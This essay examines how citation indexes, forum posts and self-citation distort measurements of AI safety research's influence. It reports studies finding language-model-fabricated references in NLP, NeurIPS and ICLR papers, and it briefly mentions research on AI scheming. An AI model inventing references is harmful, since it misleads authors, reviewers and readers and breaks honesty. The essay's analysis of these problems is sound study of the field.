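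OpenAlex appears to have about a fifth fewer references because it keeps only those that lead to another document in OpenAlex, while Web of Science and Scopus keep all of a paper's references. If we count only references to documents in the same index, the averages per paper are almost equal, at 34.9 in OpenAlex and 33.4 in each of the others. Only these internal references can add to the citation count of a paper that the index covers, so on this evidence OpenAlex is about as good as its commercial rivals.

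Culbert's team had to leave out every record without a DOI, which removed 21.7 million of OpenAlex's records for those years, or 28% of them. They also kept only papers that Scopus and Web of Science index, which excluded preprints that were never formally published. Their result is therefore about conventional publications, and it doesn't settle why counts differ for a safety paper that first appeared on arXiv and gets many of its citations from other preprints.

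*OpenAlex* reports a 2025 study that found the index suitable for citation analysis in most fields, but it also shows a document for which OpenAlex had kept five of nine references. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) describes research on African publications, where OpenAlex covers more documents than Scopus or Web of Science but has poorer information about their references. The same could easily be true of preprints. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) adds that OpenAlex classifies a broader range of material as articles than Scopus does, so their averages per article aren't comparable.

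OpenAlex also changes quickly. Between its April and May 2024 releases, it gained at least 151 million references, an increase of 7.6%. Some papers' counts must have jumped that month without anyone new citing them. Culbert and colleagues recommended caution with OpenAlex because of this and because of errors in identifying authors, some of whom were listed with more than 10,000 publications.

Semantic Scholar has been studied much less. It began with computer science and engineering, expanded to biomedicine and later absorbed Microsoft Academic's data, which is why Martín-Martín and colleagues left it out of their comparison. It may also have inherited some of the missing reference lists.

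| Index | What it includes | arXiv preprints | Versions of a paper | Access to data | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Almost anything academic on the web | Yes | Groups them, with some errors | Free to search, no bulk download | Sudden losses of coverage; easy to manipulate |
| Semantic Scholar | Papers from many fields, originally computer science | Yes | Tries to merge them | Free, with bulk access | Few independent tests |
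| OpenAlex | Publications and repositories of many kinds | Yes | Tries to merge them | Free and fully open | Missing references; confused authors; unstable counts |
| Scopus | Selected journals, proceedings and books | No | Published version only | Subscription | Duplicate records; misses most informal work |
| Web of Science Core Collection | Selected journals, proceedings and books | No | Published version only | Subscription | Lowest computer science coverage of the large commercial indexes |

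### A whole field with 3,971 citations

Azmi and colleagues searched Scopus on 20 June 2025 for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 608, dating back to 1995, with a total of 3,971 citations. They give 6,071 in one sentence of their paper, but their average of 6.53 citations per document fits the lower figure. The most cited document, an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on independent audits, had 104 citations. The collection's h-index was 32.

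Seven months later, MATS alone used Google Scholar to report about 7,800 citations and an h-index of 37. That is more citations than the earlier count gave for thirty years of AI safety research, although the MATS fellowship began only a few years ago.

ETO's 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations each, or about 1.26 million in total, which is over 300 times the Scopus total. Most of that gap comes from the definition of safety research. ETO has about 74 times as many articles because its classifier includes work on robustness or fairness that never uses the phrase "AI safety". Its articles also average about 4.3 times as many citations as those in the Scopus study. Part of that difference probably comes from Scopus's narrow coverage and part from age, since more than half of the Scopus study's 608 documents came out in 2024 or 2025.

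The list of the 20 most cited documents shows the effect of the database more directly. It includes a review of battery management for aircraft, and its last entry has 46 citations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* isn't on the list, although it has the search phrase in its title and is among the best-known papers in the field. It is probably missing because it never appeared in a journal or in conference proceedings, so Scopus has no ordinary record for it.

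Another entry is a survey of out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. It had been on arXiv since 2021, but the Scopus study lists it as a 2024 journal article with 95 citations. Papers that cited the preprint during those three years may be missing from the 95, for the same reason that the invented ICML paper lost 60 of its citations. The 2024 date also makes the survey seem to have gathered citations unusually fast.

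OpenAlex's subfield labels can also mislead anyone collecting safety papers. OpenAlex gives each document a topic and groups the topics into subfields, one of which is called "Safety Research". That subfield belongs to the social sciences and includes the topic on the ethics and social effects of AI, while work on adversarial robustness goes under artificial intelligence. Someone who downloaded everything labelled "Safety Research" would therefore get many papers on AI ethics, miss much of the technical work, and could publish a citation average for "AI safety" that is accurate for neither group. A keyword search or a trained classifier also makes errors, but the researcher knows what it was designed to find.

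### Invented references and planted documents

Citation data can also be wrong because language models sometimes make up references, and authors have been submitting papers that contain them. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked the 2024 and 2025 papers from three major language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops. Nearly 300 papers had at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) cites an analysis that found fabricated references in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1%. It also cites an analysis of ICLR 2026 submissions that found more than 50 fabricated references, including some in papers that reviewers had scored 8 out of 10.

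Fabricated references are also increasing in computing education, on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. SIGCSE TS had the most, with 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

Fabricated references have so far had hardly any effect on citation counts. *Compound Deception* examines 100 of them from NeurIPS 2025. If the average accepted paper has 50 references, the conference's papers contain about 264,500, and 100 is 0.04% of that. The true number of fabricated references is presumably higher, since some go undetected, but it would have to be many times higher to matter. A reference to a nonexistent paper adds nothing to a real paper's count unless matching software attaches it to a similar title. In one example from *Testing Our Foundations*, the title and conference were real but every author was wrong, so software that matches references by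 title would add a citation to the real paper.

Fabricated references matter more for the doubt they cast on a paper's other references. An author who didn't notice that a cited paper doesn't exist can't have read it, and may not have read the real papers on the list either. If language models increasingly choose the references, well-known safety papers could collect citations from people who have never opened them. Nobody has measured how common this is, and it is easy to prove only when the cited paper doesn't exist.

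Manipulation is a separate problem, mainly for Google Scholar. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, put six documents by a made-up researcher on a university website. Google Scholar indexed them, and the citation counts of the authors they cited rose sharply. Manipulation was still possible over a decade later. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, searched about 1.6 million profiles for suspicious patterns and found a service that sold citations. Posing as a fictional author, they bought 50 citations from it.

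No study suggests that safety researchers buy citations. Fifty false citations would go unnoticed on a paper with several thousand, but they would matter for a junior researcher with only a handful of real ones. One small order could badly mislead a selection committee that relied on Google Scholar. Google Scholar is vulnerable because its software accepts nearly anything that looks like a paper, which is also why it is good at finding preprints.

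### Choosing an index

Google Scholar is the best choice for measuring the overall attention to a single paper that first appeared on arXiv. Anyone looking up the count should record the date, search for any earlier title, and check that the paper's versions are grouped under one entry. Even then, the count includes few citations from forum posts.

Google Scholar's lists are hard to download, so it is a poor choice for studying hundreds of papers or identifying citing authors. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are more practical. They are weak at merging versions of the same paper, but a researcher can manage this by checking the most cited papers by hand, since those few papers make up most of any citation total.

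Scopus and Web of Science are useful for the narrower question of whether safety research has reached the formal literature of other disciplines. A hospital physicist who cites a paper on out-of-distribution detection will probably do so in a journal that both indexes cover, and the counts are easier to interpret because they exclude preprints. A low count in either index is very weak evidence that machine learning researchers have ignored a paper.

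The best way to measure growth is to sort the citing documents from a single download by publication date. Comparing a count from 2024 with one from 2026 mixes new citations with older ones that were added to the index since 2024. Even when sorted by date, the latest months will always look low, because an index is most likely to be missing the newest papers.

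## Research on forums and company web pages that indexes miss

Much alignment research is published as forum posts or web pages, and even a well-chosen index is little help with these. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 707 arXiv papers, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, and 372 full-length papers and reports that were not on arXiv.

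### Three posts for every paper

Kirchner's team used much stricter rules for choosing papers than for choosing forum posts. They started with the papers in Riedel and Deibel's database for donors, added more from two other bibliographies and a newsletter, and excluded everything that wasn't about alignment. They downloaded every post on the forum up to 21 March 2022 except event announcements.

They also missed a lot of papers. In their data, the yearly number of papers dropped sharply after 2019 while the number of posts kept growing, so they suspected a gap in their search. They trained a classifier to distinguish their alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. Given one paper of each kind, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They ran it on the AI section of arXiv and added the 4,621 papers that scored above their threshold, and the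 drop disappeared.

Those additions bring the total to about 5,300 papers, or 2.5 for every post. Without them, there were three posts for every paper. Many of the added papers probably aren't alignment research. Alignment papers are much rarer in arXiv's AI section than they were in the classifier's training data, so its mistakes would make up a larger share of what it selected. It's unclear from these figures whether alignment researchers write more posts or more papers, but they write many of both.

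Posts and papers also take very different amounts of work. One researcher estimated that writing a forum post on why people study the theory of agents took less than 20 hours, though most of the thinking had happened earlier. Turning it into an arXiv paper took the same researcher another 89 hours, and a co-author 20 to 60 more. Other posts are full research reports, and some only announce a paper already on arXiv, so a count of posts and papers can include the same project twice. A few people also post extremely often. In the part of the collection on the theoretical foundations of alignment, Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 of the 988 items.

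To compare posts with papers, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model that converts a title and abstract into 768 numbers, which are similar for documents on similar subjects. An algorithm then sorted the documents into five groups. Work on theory, human values and governance appeared mostly on the forum, while work on reinforcement learning agents and language models appeared mostly on arXiv. Many posts have no abstract, so the team used the first few paragraphs instead. Some of the separation could therefore come from the difference between an informal opening and a formal abstract. But the pattern is plausible, since theorists can finish a project without running experiments that conference reviewers would want to see.

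If it is right, indexes miss some kinds of alignment research much more than others. A comparison based on citations would favour applied research over theory even if both had influenced the same number of people.

### Why researchers skip formal papers

In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer quotes, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote that safety researchers outside academia usually told him they didn't publish at machine learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy and had nobody who wanted to do it. Speed is another common reason, because even a fast conference takes about three months. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have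 no time to spend on writing.

How accurately citations measure influence depends on which of these reasons applies. A researcher who writes only for existing collaborators isn't trying to influence the wider field, so a citation count near zero may well be accurate. But a researcher who never learned to write a conference paper may have many outside readers, and the same count would then understate their influence.

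Researchers argued about Krueger's complaint in the comments. One said that getting results into a conference could halve some projects' research output, and that a blog post without community jargon would be about as likely to reach machine learning researchers. Another replied that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so authors who consider only the effect on their own work will publish too little. He added that reviewers would quickly reject some forum research for duplicating work its authors hadn't heard of. Settling the disagreement would mainly require data on who reads what, which neither had.

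Formal publication makes research easier to find. A former consultant who wrote evidence summaries for companies and governments reported almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar and similar databases didn't list. Posting a preprint on arXiv solves most of this problem without peer review. One arXiv paper, expanded from a forum post on ways that a measure can fail once people optimise for it, had seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by 2022. That doesn't prove that arXiv brought in the readers, because about a hundred hours of work also went into improving the text.

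arXiv also has moderators, who turn some research away. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, submitted a well-known forum post on grokking, which is when a model starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The moderators rejected a crude PDF of the post and later a properly typeset version, without giving a reason. Research can therefore be missing from arXiv even though its authors tried to put it there.

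### Lost posts and uncited copies

An index can count citations to a post only if it has some record of the post. Without a record, OpenAlex drops the citation, while Scopus and Web of Science keep it only as a secondary entry.

Google Scholar includes more of this work. Eve (2014), in *Google Scholar will count a blog post as an article*, noticed that his profile treated a blog post as an article once somebody had cited it. Google Scholar also lists some forum posts directly, but not reliably. Slattery (2022), in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, found results from the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares many readers with LessWrong. Their titles were wrong, and he couldn't tell how Google Scholar had chosen them. Someone then searched Google Scholar for every post from that forum and found only about 48.

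Forum operators could probably fix some of these omissions. In a comment on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, the essayist Gwern explains that he got his personal website into Google Scholar by adding a few hidden tags to each page with its title, author, date and address. He still has to merge duplicate entries by hand now and then. In *What are the requirements for being citable*, a LessWrong user doubted that enough of the site's content would have the right format to meet Google Scholar's requirements, but thought that the Alignment Forum might qualify.

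Indexes can also undercount citations when research appears both on a company's web page and on arXiv. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research as long interactive articles on its Transformer Circuits website. Some of these also have an arXiv version, but readers tend to cite the web page. Suppose 300 papers cite the web article and five cite the arXiv copy. Unless an index recognises them as the same work, someone who looks up the arXiv record will see five citations and may conclude that hardly anyone noticed the research. This is arguably worse than having no record, since people who find no record at least have a reason to look elsewhere.

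A former member of the team behind Transformer Circuits looked through a new database of safety papers and suggested adding the team's articles. Most of them were already there, but the former member had missed them because their arXiv versions had almost no citations. Some of the team's research isn't on arXiv at all, including monthly updates and extra results that appear only in the web articles.

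### A database that Claude compiled

A former quantitative trader new to AI safety built that database in 2026, using Anthropic's language model Claude. The trader first gathered about 350 safety papers from Claude's searches and existing lists, then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of those as AI safety papers, then read, summarized and tagged each one. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, nearly all from 2020 or later.

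The trader acknowledges that this method under-represents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version. The original search found a couple of posts, but the citation step was unlikely to add many more, because it can only find posts that are indexed as citing documents with a machine-readable reference list. Forum authors usually link to papers in the text instead, so a post could discuss ten of the original 350 papers in depth and still appear to cite none of them.

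The method also works against formal papers that cite posts. Suppose that a paper has n references to other formal safety papers, and that each has an independent probability p of being among the original 350. The probability that the paper reaches the threshold of three is

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If p is 0.2, a paper with ten such references has a 32% chance of inclusion. If a paper also cites ten pieces of safety research but five are forum posts, n is only 5 and the chance falls to 6%. These numbers are invented, and real references aren't independent, but the threshold would have the same effect with more realistic numbers. Papers that rely heavily on forum research are the most important ones to find when measuring its influence, and they are especially likely to be missing.

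Claude's reading doesn't correct for this, because Claude reads only the papers the citation search found. After readers raised the problem, the trader began working on a way to add forum posts from an existing public dataset.

### The logit lens

The "logit lens" is probably the best example of a method from a forum post that entered the formal literature. In 2020 a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong, which proposes the method as a simple way to see what a language model would predict partway through its calculation.

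The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 48 layers. For each position in a text, every layer passes on a list of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a large matrix, W, to get a score for each of the 50,257 word fragments in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next fragment. nostalgebraist did the same with the output of earlier layers. Leaving out a scaling step, the prediction at layer ℓ is

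$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell),$$

where h is the layer's list of numbers and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities.

The predictions often made sense by the middle layers and improved from there, even though the model itself converts only the last layer's output into scores for word fragments. In one example, the model had been given a paper's abstract up to "We train GPT-3, an aut". Its early prediction would have completed the word as "autoreceptor", but this later changed to the correct "autoregressive".

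Academic researchers adopted the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the original method gave implausible predictions for some other models, such as BLOOM and GPT Neo, and presents a refinement. It cites "nostalgebraist, 2020" as it would a paper. The Bau Lab, a university research group, teaches the logit lens in its course material and credits an "anonymous blog post" with the first attempt to interpret the internal workings of a GPT-like model.

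A reader later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had introduced essentially the same method a few months before the post. The post still influenced the people who learned the method from it, but its counterfactual impact is smaller if others would soon have learned it from the BERT paper.

The same reader guessed that *interpreting GPT* was the LessWrong post with the most academic citations and asked whether anyone had statistics, but nobody replied with any. The post has a pseudonymous author and no DOI, so indexes are likely to undercount its citations. OpenAlex will discard the citation in the tuned lens paper unless it has a record of the post. An ordinary Scopus search can't count citations to the post, even those from journal articles. Google Scholar can build an entry from the citations alone, but it may split the total if citing papers give different titles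 or link to different copies.

### Searching reference lists

A more reliable way to count citations to posts is to search the papers themselves. An analyst can download the full text of many papers and search their reference lists for the addresses of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, which mirrors both. Some authors cite a post without its address, so the analyst should also search for the post's title and for names such as "nostalgebraist". Someone then has to check the matches by hand and note who wrote each citing paper. Of the available substitutes, this is the best measure of influence outside the forum, because the citing authors may never have had an account there.

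The result will still be too low, because some authors will cite the tuned lens paper instead of the post it built on, and others will describe the method without naming it. Katz and Belinkov, in the abstract of *VISIT*, a 2023 paper on visualising language models, write that recent advances make it possible to project a model's hidden states onto its vocabulary. The logit lens does this, but the abstract doesn't use the term, so a search of abstracts for "logit lens" would miss the paper.

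Searching formal papers also misses research that appears only on the forum. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the logit lens with J-Lens, a newer method from Anthropic that is meant to correct the logit lens's weakness in early layers. It reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Anthropic's researchers and their critics were both still comparing new work with the logit lens, which comes from a 2020 blog post, but no index will count the critics' use as a citation of that post.

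### Votes, reviews and links between posts

Only forum members can vote on posts, and a post's vote total is its karma. Karma accumulates mostly in the days after publication, before anyone can know whether other researchers will use the work. A high score therefore shows that a post appealed to LessWrong readers, but it provides almost no evidence about anyone else.

In LessWrong's annual review, members try to judge posts with more hindsight by nominating posts from an earlier year, writing reviews and voting again. In *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, the organisers say the purpose is to take stock of progress on the site and reward good work. The number of participants can be small. In *2018 Review*, Ben Pace reported that 59 of 430 eligible voters took part and that 39 users wrote 120 reviews.

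According to *2019 review voting results*, the outcome had little correlation with karma in either of the first two years, which the organisers took as a sign that the review was worth the effort. They may be right, since a vote that repeated the karma ranking would be pointless, but a few dozen people voting more or less at random would also produce a low correlation. One could test the review by checking whether highly ranked posts later received more citations in formal papers than other posts with similar karma. Even if they did, the ranking would only predict outside influence rather than measure it, because the voters are LessWrong members.

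Links from other posts are better evidence of use, since an author who links to a post had at least some reason to mention it. The page for *interpreting GPT* lists about 75 posts and comments that link to it. Six date from 2020 and 2021, 20 from 2023 and ten from the first seven months of 2026, so forum authors were still referring to the method almost six years later. The total needs some cleaning, however, because twelve of the links come from comments and three come from different versions of the same reading list.

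Nearly all of these links come from LessWrong, so they can't show that the logit lens influenced anyone outside the forum. But many forum authors also write formal papers, so an analyst could use the links to find those authors and check whether their papers use the method. This would catch some papers that never give the post's address or title.

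## Self-citation and closed research communities

Citations, like links between forum posts, can come mostly from one small community. If a few hundred safety researchers mostly cite one another, their papers can reach respectable citation counts while other machine learning researchers hardly notice them.

Suppose an interpretability researcher at Anthropic writes a paper and cites it in her next one. This is self-citation in the usual sense. A colleague at Anthropic who has never written anything with her also cites the first paper, which is citation within an organisation. A MATS fellow in London, who reads the same forum and goes to the same workshops, cites it too. This is community self-citation, meaning citation between different authors in the same small research community. Finally, a computer vision researcher in Seoul, outside this community, finds the paper through a search and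 cites it.

The count goes up by four, but only the citation from Seoul is good evidence that the paper reached people outside safety research. The fellow's citation may still reflect influence, since the paper could have changed what the fellow works on, but it is weak evidence of influence on the wider field.

### What self-citation filters remove

The usual filter drops a citation if the citing and cited papers share an author. It relies on author lists because nearly every index record has one, while affiliations are often missing or ambiguous, and people change jobs. A fellow may list the university where she is doing her PhD rather than the fellowship that supported the research. The filter also doesn't exclude citations between different members of the AI safety community, because no index records who belongs to it.

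*Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a free tool that filters out more than self-citations. It sorts a researcher's OpenAlex citations by the closest connection it can find between the citing and cited authors: same person, co-author, co-author of a co-author, same institution, or no detected connection. In a demonstration on Alam's own record of 122 citations, 12 were self-citations, 6 came from co-authors, 101 had no detected connection, and 3 lacked enough information to classify. Excluding those 3, the external share (citations with no detected connection) was 101/119, or about 85%. Removing only self-citations would have left 90%. For six other, unnamed researchers, the external share ranged from 64% to 86%.

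Alam has not yet tested whether the scores match people's reasons for citing, and warns against using them for hiring or funding. The scores also have no level for a community. The fellow in London would count as external unless a chain of co-authors connected her to the Anthropic researcher. Co-authors of co-authors are a rough substitute for a community, but they leave out people who interact only on the forum and include outsiders, such as a vision researcher who once co-wrote a 50-author paper with one of the Anthropic researcher's collaborators.

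### How much in-group citation is normal

Researchers have good reasons to cite themselves and their colleagues. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) gives earlier estimates of self-citation of 10 to 40%, depending on the field, and points out that a team naturally builds on its own previous results. A group that has spent five years on one technique would mislead its readers if it didn't cite its earlier papers.

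It is less clear whether people also favour their collaborators. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2012), in *A Small World of Citations?*, sorted the references in over 2.6 million papers by how closely the citing and cited authors were connected. Self-citations, meaning references to papers with at least one author in common, made up around 20% of references in the natural and medical sciences and 10% in the social sciences. After allowing for the number of collaborators available to cite, Wallace and colleagues found little tendency to favour collaborators. Citations to recent co-authors were common in some fields, especially astronomy, where papers can have very long author lists. People with hundreds of co-authors will often cite one of them even if they pay no attention to who wrote a paper.

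A newer study of American economists found a stronger effect. In *Citation proximus*, Kozlowski, Pradier and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which pairs of papers had a citation between them, using 264,436 pairs that did and a similar number that didn't. Close ties in the collaboration network were the best predictor, followed closely by similarity between the papers' titles and abstracts. They counted self-citation as the closest tie, and it accounted for nearly 20% of the citing pairs, so their result isn't directly comparable with the older one.

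Economists evidently cite people they know, and they also cite papers on the same subject. In a small field such as AI safety, the people a researcher knows often wrote the papers on that subject. A researcher studying whether models conceal their goals will mostly cite other safety researchers, because hardly anyone else has studied it. A high share of in-group citations could therefore mean that a community is closed, or only that its subject is specialised.

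### Comparing the observed share with the expected share

To tell these apart, one can divide the group's observed share of its own citations by the share one would expect from its output:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{s}{p}$$

Here s is the share of the group's citations that come from its own papers, and p is the share of all relevant papers that the group wrote. If everyone cited the group at the same rate, s would equal p and the ratio s/p would be 1. If a group writes 16% of the relevant papers and supplies 60% (an invented figure) of its own citations, the ratio is 0.60/0.16, or about 3.8, so the group supplies nearly four times its expected share.

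An in-group share of 60% would be unremarkable for a group that wrote 55% of the relevant papers. The ratio can't exceed 1/p, however, which makes groups of different sizes hard to compare. With 16% of the papers the maximum is 6.25, and with half of them it is 2. A fairer comparison between groups is how often an average paper from inside cites the group, relative to an average paper from outside:

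$$\frac{s/p}{(1-s)/(1-p)} = \frac{0.60/0.16}{0.40/0.84} \approx 7.9$$

Suppose a group writes half the papers and supplies 90% of its own citations. The simple ratio is only 1.8 (90% divided by 50%), but a paper from inside the group cites the group nine times as often as a paper from outside does. By this second measure, the larger group is the more closed of the two.

The result depends heavily on which papers count as relevant. Suppose the first group's 16% is its share of papers on language model safety. The same group might write 1% of all machine learning papers and 40% of those on concealed goals. Even if its in-group share stayed at 60%, the ratio would be 60 against the whole field and 1.5 against the narrow topic. Most of the 60 would arise because researchers in unrelated areas, such as protein folding, have no reason to cite papers on concealed goals. The findings on economists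 suggest that a better baseline would match each inside paper with outside papers that have similar abstracts and compare how often they cite the group.

The group's popularity doesn't distort this ratio, because a popular paper gains citations from both inside and outside the group. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), a study of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences, uses a similar-looking measure that popularity does affect. Its Citation Preference Ratio divides the citations that a type of paper receives from all AI papers by the number expected from its share of output. A value above 1 means the papers are popular, but it doesn't show who cites them.

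The number of outside citations is more useful for judging a paper's influence on machine learning than the in-group ratio, which, even when correct, measures how closed a group is. A paper with 1,000 citations, 60% of them from its own community, has 400 from outside, while a paper with 50 citations, 10% of them from its own community, has 45. The first paper has a much higher in-group share but probably far more influence on the field. The ratio is still useful as a warning that the total citation count may be misleading.

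### Who writes papers with whom

No published study appears to have measured community self-citation in safety research. The closest studies examine co-authorship, which doesn't require citation data.

The largest study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examined how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They kept papers that matched a safety or ethics keyword, then had a language model discard those that weren't about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their author network covers the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers and links those who wrote a paper together.

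Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. To test whether chance could explain this, they compared the real network with two randomized versions, called null models. One kept the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of collaborators the same. The real network was significantly more divided than either.

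Part of that division comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. They scored each paper by the proportion of its matching keywords that were about safety, and then scored authors by their papers. Two people who write a safety paper together therefore both move towards the safety label, which makes them look alike even if neither cares which camp the other belongs to. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would have counted towards both their scores. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity, so the shuffled networks would look less divided than the real one even if people ignored camps when choosing coauthors. Roytburg and Miller also classify 51% of the authors in this network as mixed, and don't explain how they treated them when calculating the 83.1%.

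They also looked for authors who connect the two sides by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. Most chains passed through a few very well-connected people.

| Share of shortest safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

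Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes over 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the figures in their table are for authors. The version published in July 2026 keeps this wording. The figures are nearly as high when the labels are shuffled. A few prolific people would connect most of this network however it was divided, so their importance isn't specific to the gap between safety and ethics.

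Chains of at most five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. This supports some separation between the two groups. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

We can't tell from any of this how well safety research is connected to machine learning as a whole, because the filtered data contain only safety and ethics papers. A safety researcher who mostly works with computer vision or optimisation researchers would look the same in these data as one who works only with other safety researchers.

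A smaller study came out in 2026, when a group of social science PhD students mapped the authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and comparing their list with four expert reading lists, because they wanted to capture what people in the field consider its canon. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Each pair of authors on a paper with n authors gets a link of weight

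$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

so two people who write a paper alone have a link of 1, and two people on a ten-author paper have a link of 1/3.

Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected component, meaning that a chain of co-authors links any two of them. This is weaker evidence of a unified field than it may seem, because one shared author is enough to join two large groups, and papers on the same reading lists are likely to share authors. The connections again depended on relatively few people. Authors with more than one affiliation across the papers were under 10% of the total but over 60% of the quarter who most often lay on the shortest chains between others.

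Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but ranked well below elite universities on a measure that rewards having well-connected partners. The students concluded that the companies are comparatively insular. That seems plausible, since companies often can't share unreleased models with outsiders. Their papers may still have substantial outside influence, because anyone can cite a paper written entirely by Anthropic staff.

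Readers of the study thought 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS alone has contributed to about 185, and guessed that adding papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes borrow mentors from companies and universities, and their fellows may list a university as their affiliation, so universities could look more central than they are. Another reader objected that the choice of papers reflected what a few people and forums treat as canonical. The students agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be a useful check, but had worried that choosing papers by keyword would distort the results because the field is so fragmented.

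### Why both studies avoided citations

Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because they were studying collaboration rather than influence, and co-authorship shows people working together. They had considered using citations as well, but couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in a field that moves quickly and publishes so much in posts and preprints. They also found citations a noisy and imperfect sign of how readers received an idea, since a citation can be approving or critical.

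These reasons make sense for their purposes, but co-authorship is a poor substitute for citation in studying influence. Two groups that never collaborate can read each other's work closely, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their results don't rule this out.

Older work on safety research does use citations. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map from Georgetown's CSET that groups papers by their citation links. They looked for clusters with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what people want instead of specifying it directly). They kept eight of 42 candidate clusters, with 15,197 papers in total. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples.

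General writing about AI risk formed its own cluster. The most cited work in it was *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues wrote that paper for machine learning researchers, but its citations placed it with books about superintelligence rather than with technical work on robustness. People may have cited it mostly when discussing AI risk in general. But a paper about five different problems would be hard to place in any one technical cluster, and it may still have influenced people in several of them.

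Toner and Acharya describe the size and subject of each cluster but not the share of citations that stay inside it, so we can't get s in the ratio from their results. The clusters also predate most research on the safety of large language models.

Someone could measure s directly with the methods of *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI. It counts each paper's citations twice, once from anywhere in OpenAlex and once from the other papers in its own collection of 692. The two counts ranked the areas of bias research in almost the same order. For safety papers, subtracting the second count from the first would give the number of citations from outside the collection. The result would depend heavily on the inclusion rule, since a broad collection such as ETO's would treat many ordinary robustness researchers as insiders.

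For the most famous papers, we can already put a rough limit on how many citations come from the safety community. A paper can cite another only once, so a community that has written 4,000 papers can give any one paper at most 4,000 citations. The safety database that Claude compiled in 2026 has close to 4,000 papers, and *Concrete Problems* has about 5,000 citations on Google Scholar. At least 1,000 of those must come from outside the database, and probably far more, since it's unlikely that every paper in it cites *Concrete Problems*. Some of these will come from safety papers that the database missed. This limit is useless for a paper with 60 citations, because the community could easily have supplied all of them.

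### Interpretability and the methods it rediscovered

A community can also be closed because its members read little outside work. In Transformer's article on insularity, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The logit lens may be an example, since the paper on BERT had described it first.

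Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe attributed some of the topic's popularity among NLP academics to incentives. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," they wrote in 2024. Transformer also quotes a warning from a paper on AI scheming that a small set of overlapping authors from one tight-knit community wrote most of the work claiming to find scheming. If so, ten papers that cite one another in support of a claim may be much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations.

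Defenders of the community mostly point to trust and the slowness of conferences. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, said it was much easier to work with people he already knew than to assess strangers. Alignment researchers also had few people to choose from, having worked almost alone for close to a decade. Academics are partly responsible for this, because until recently most of them dismissed alignment as a fringe subject. Saphra compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

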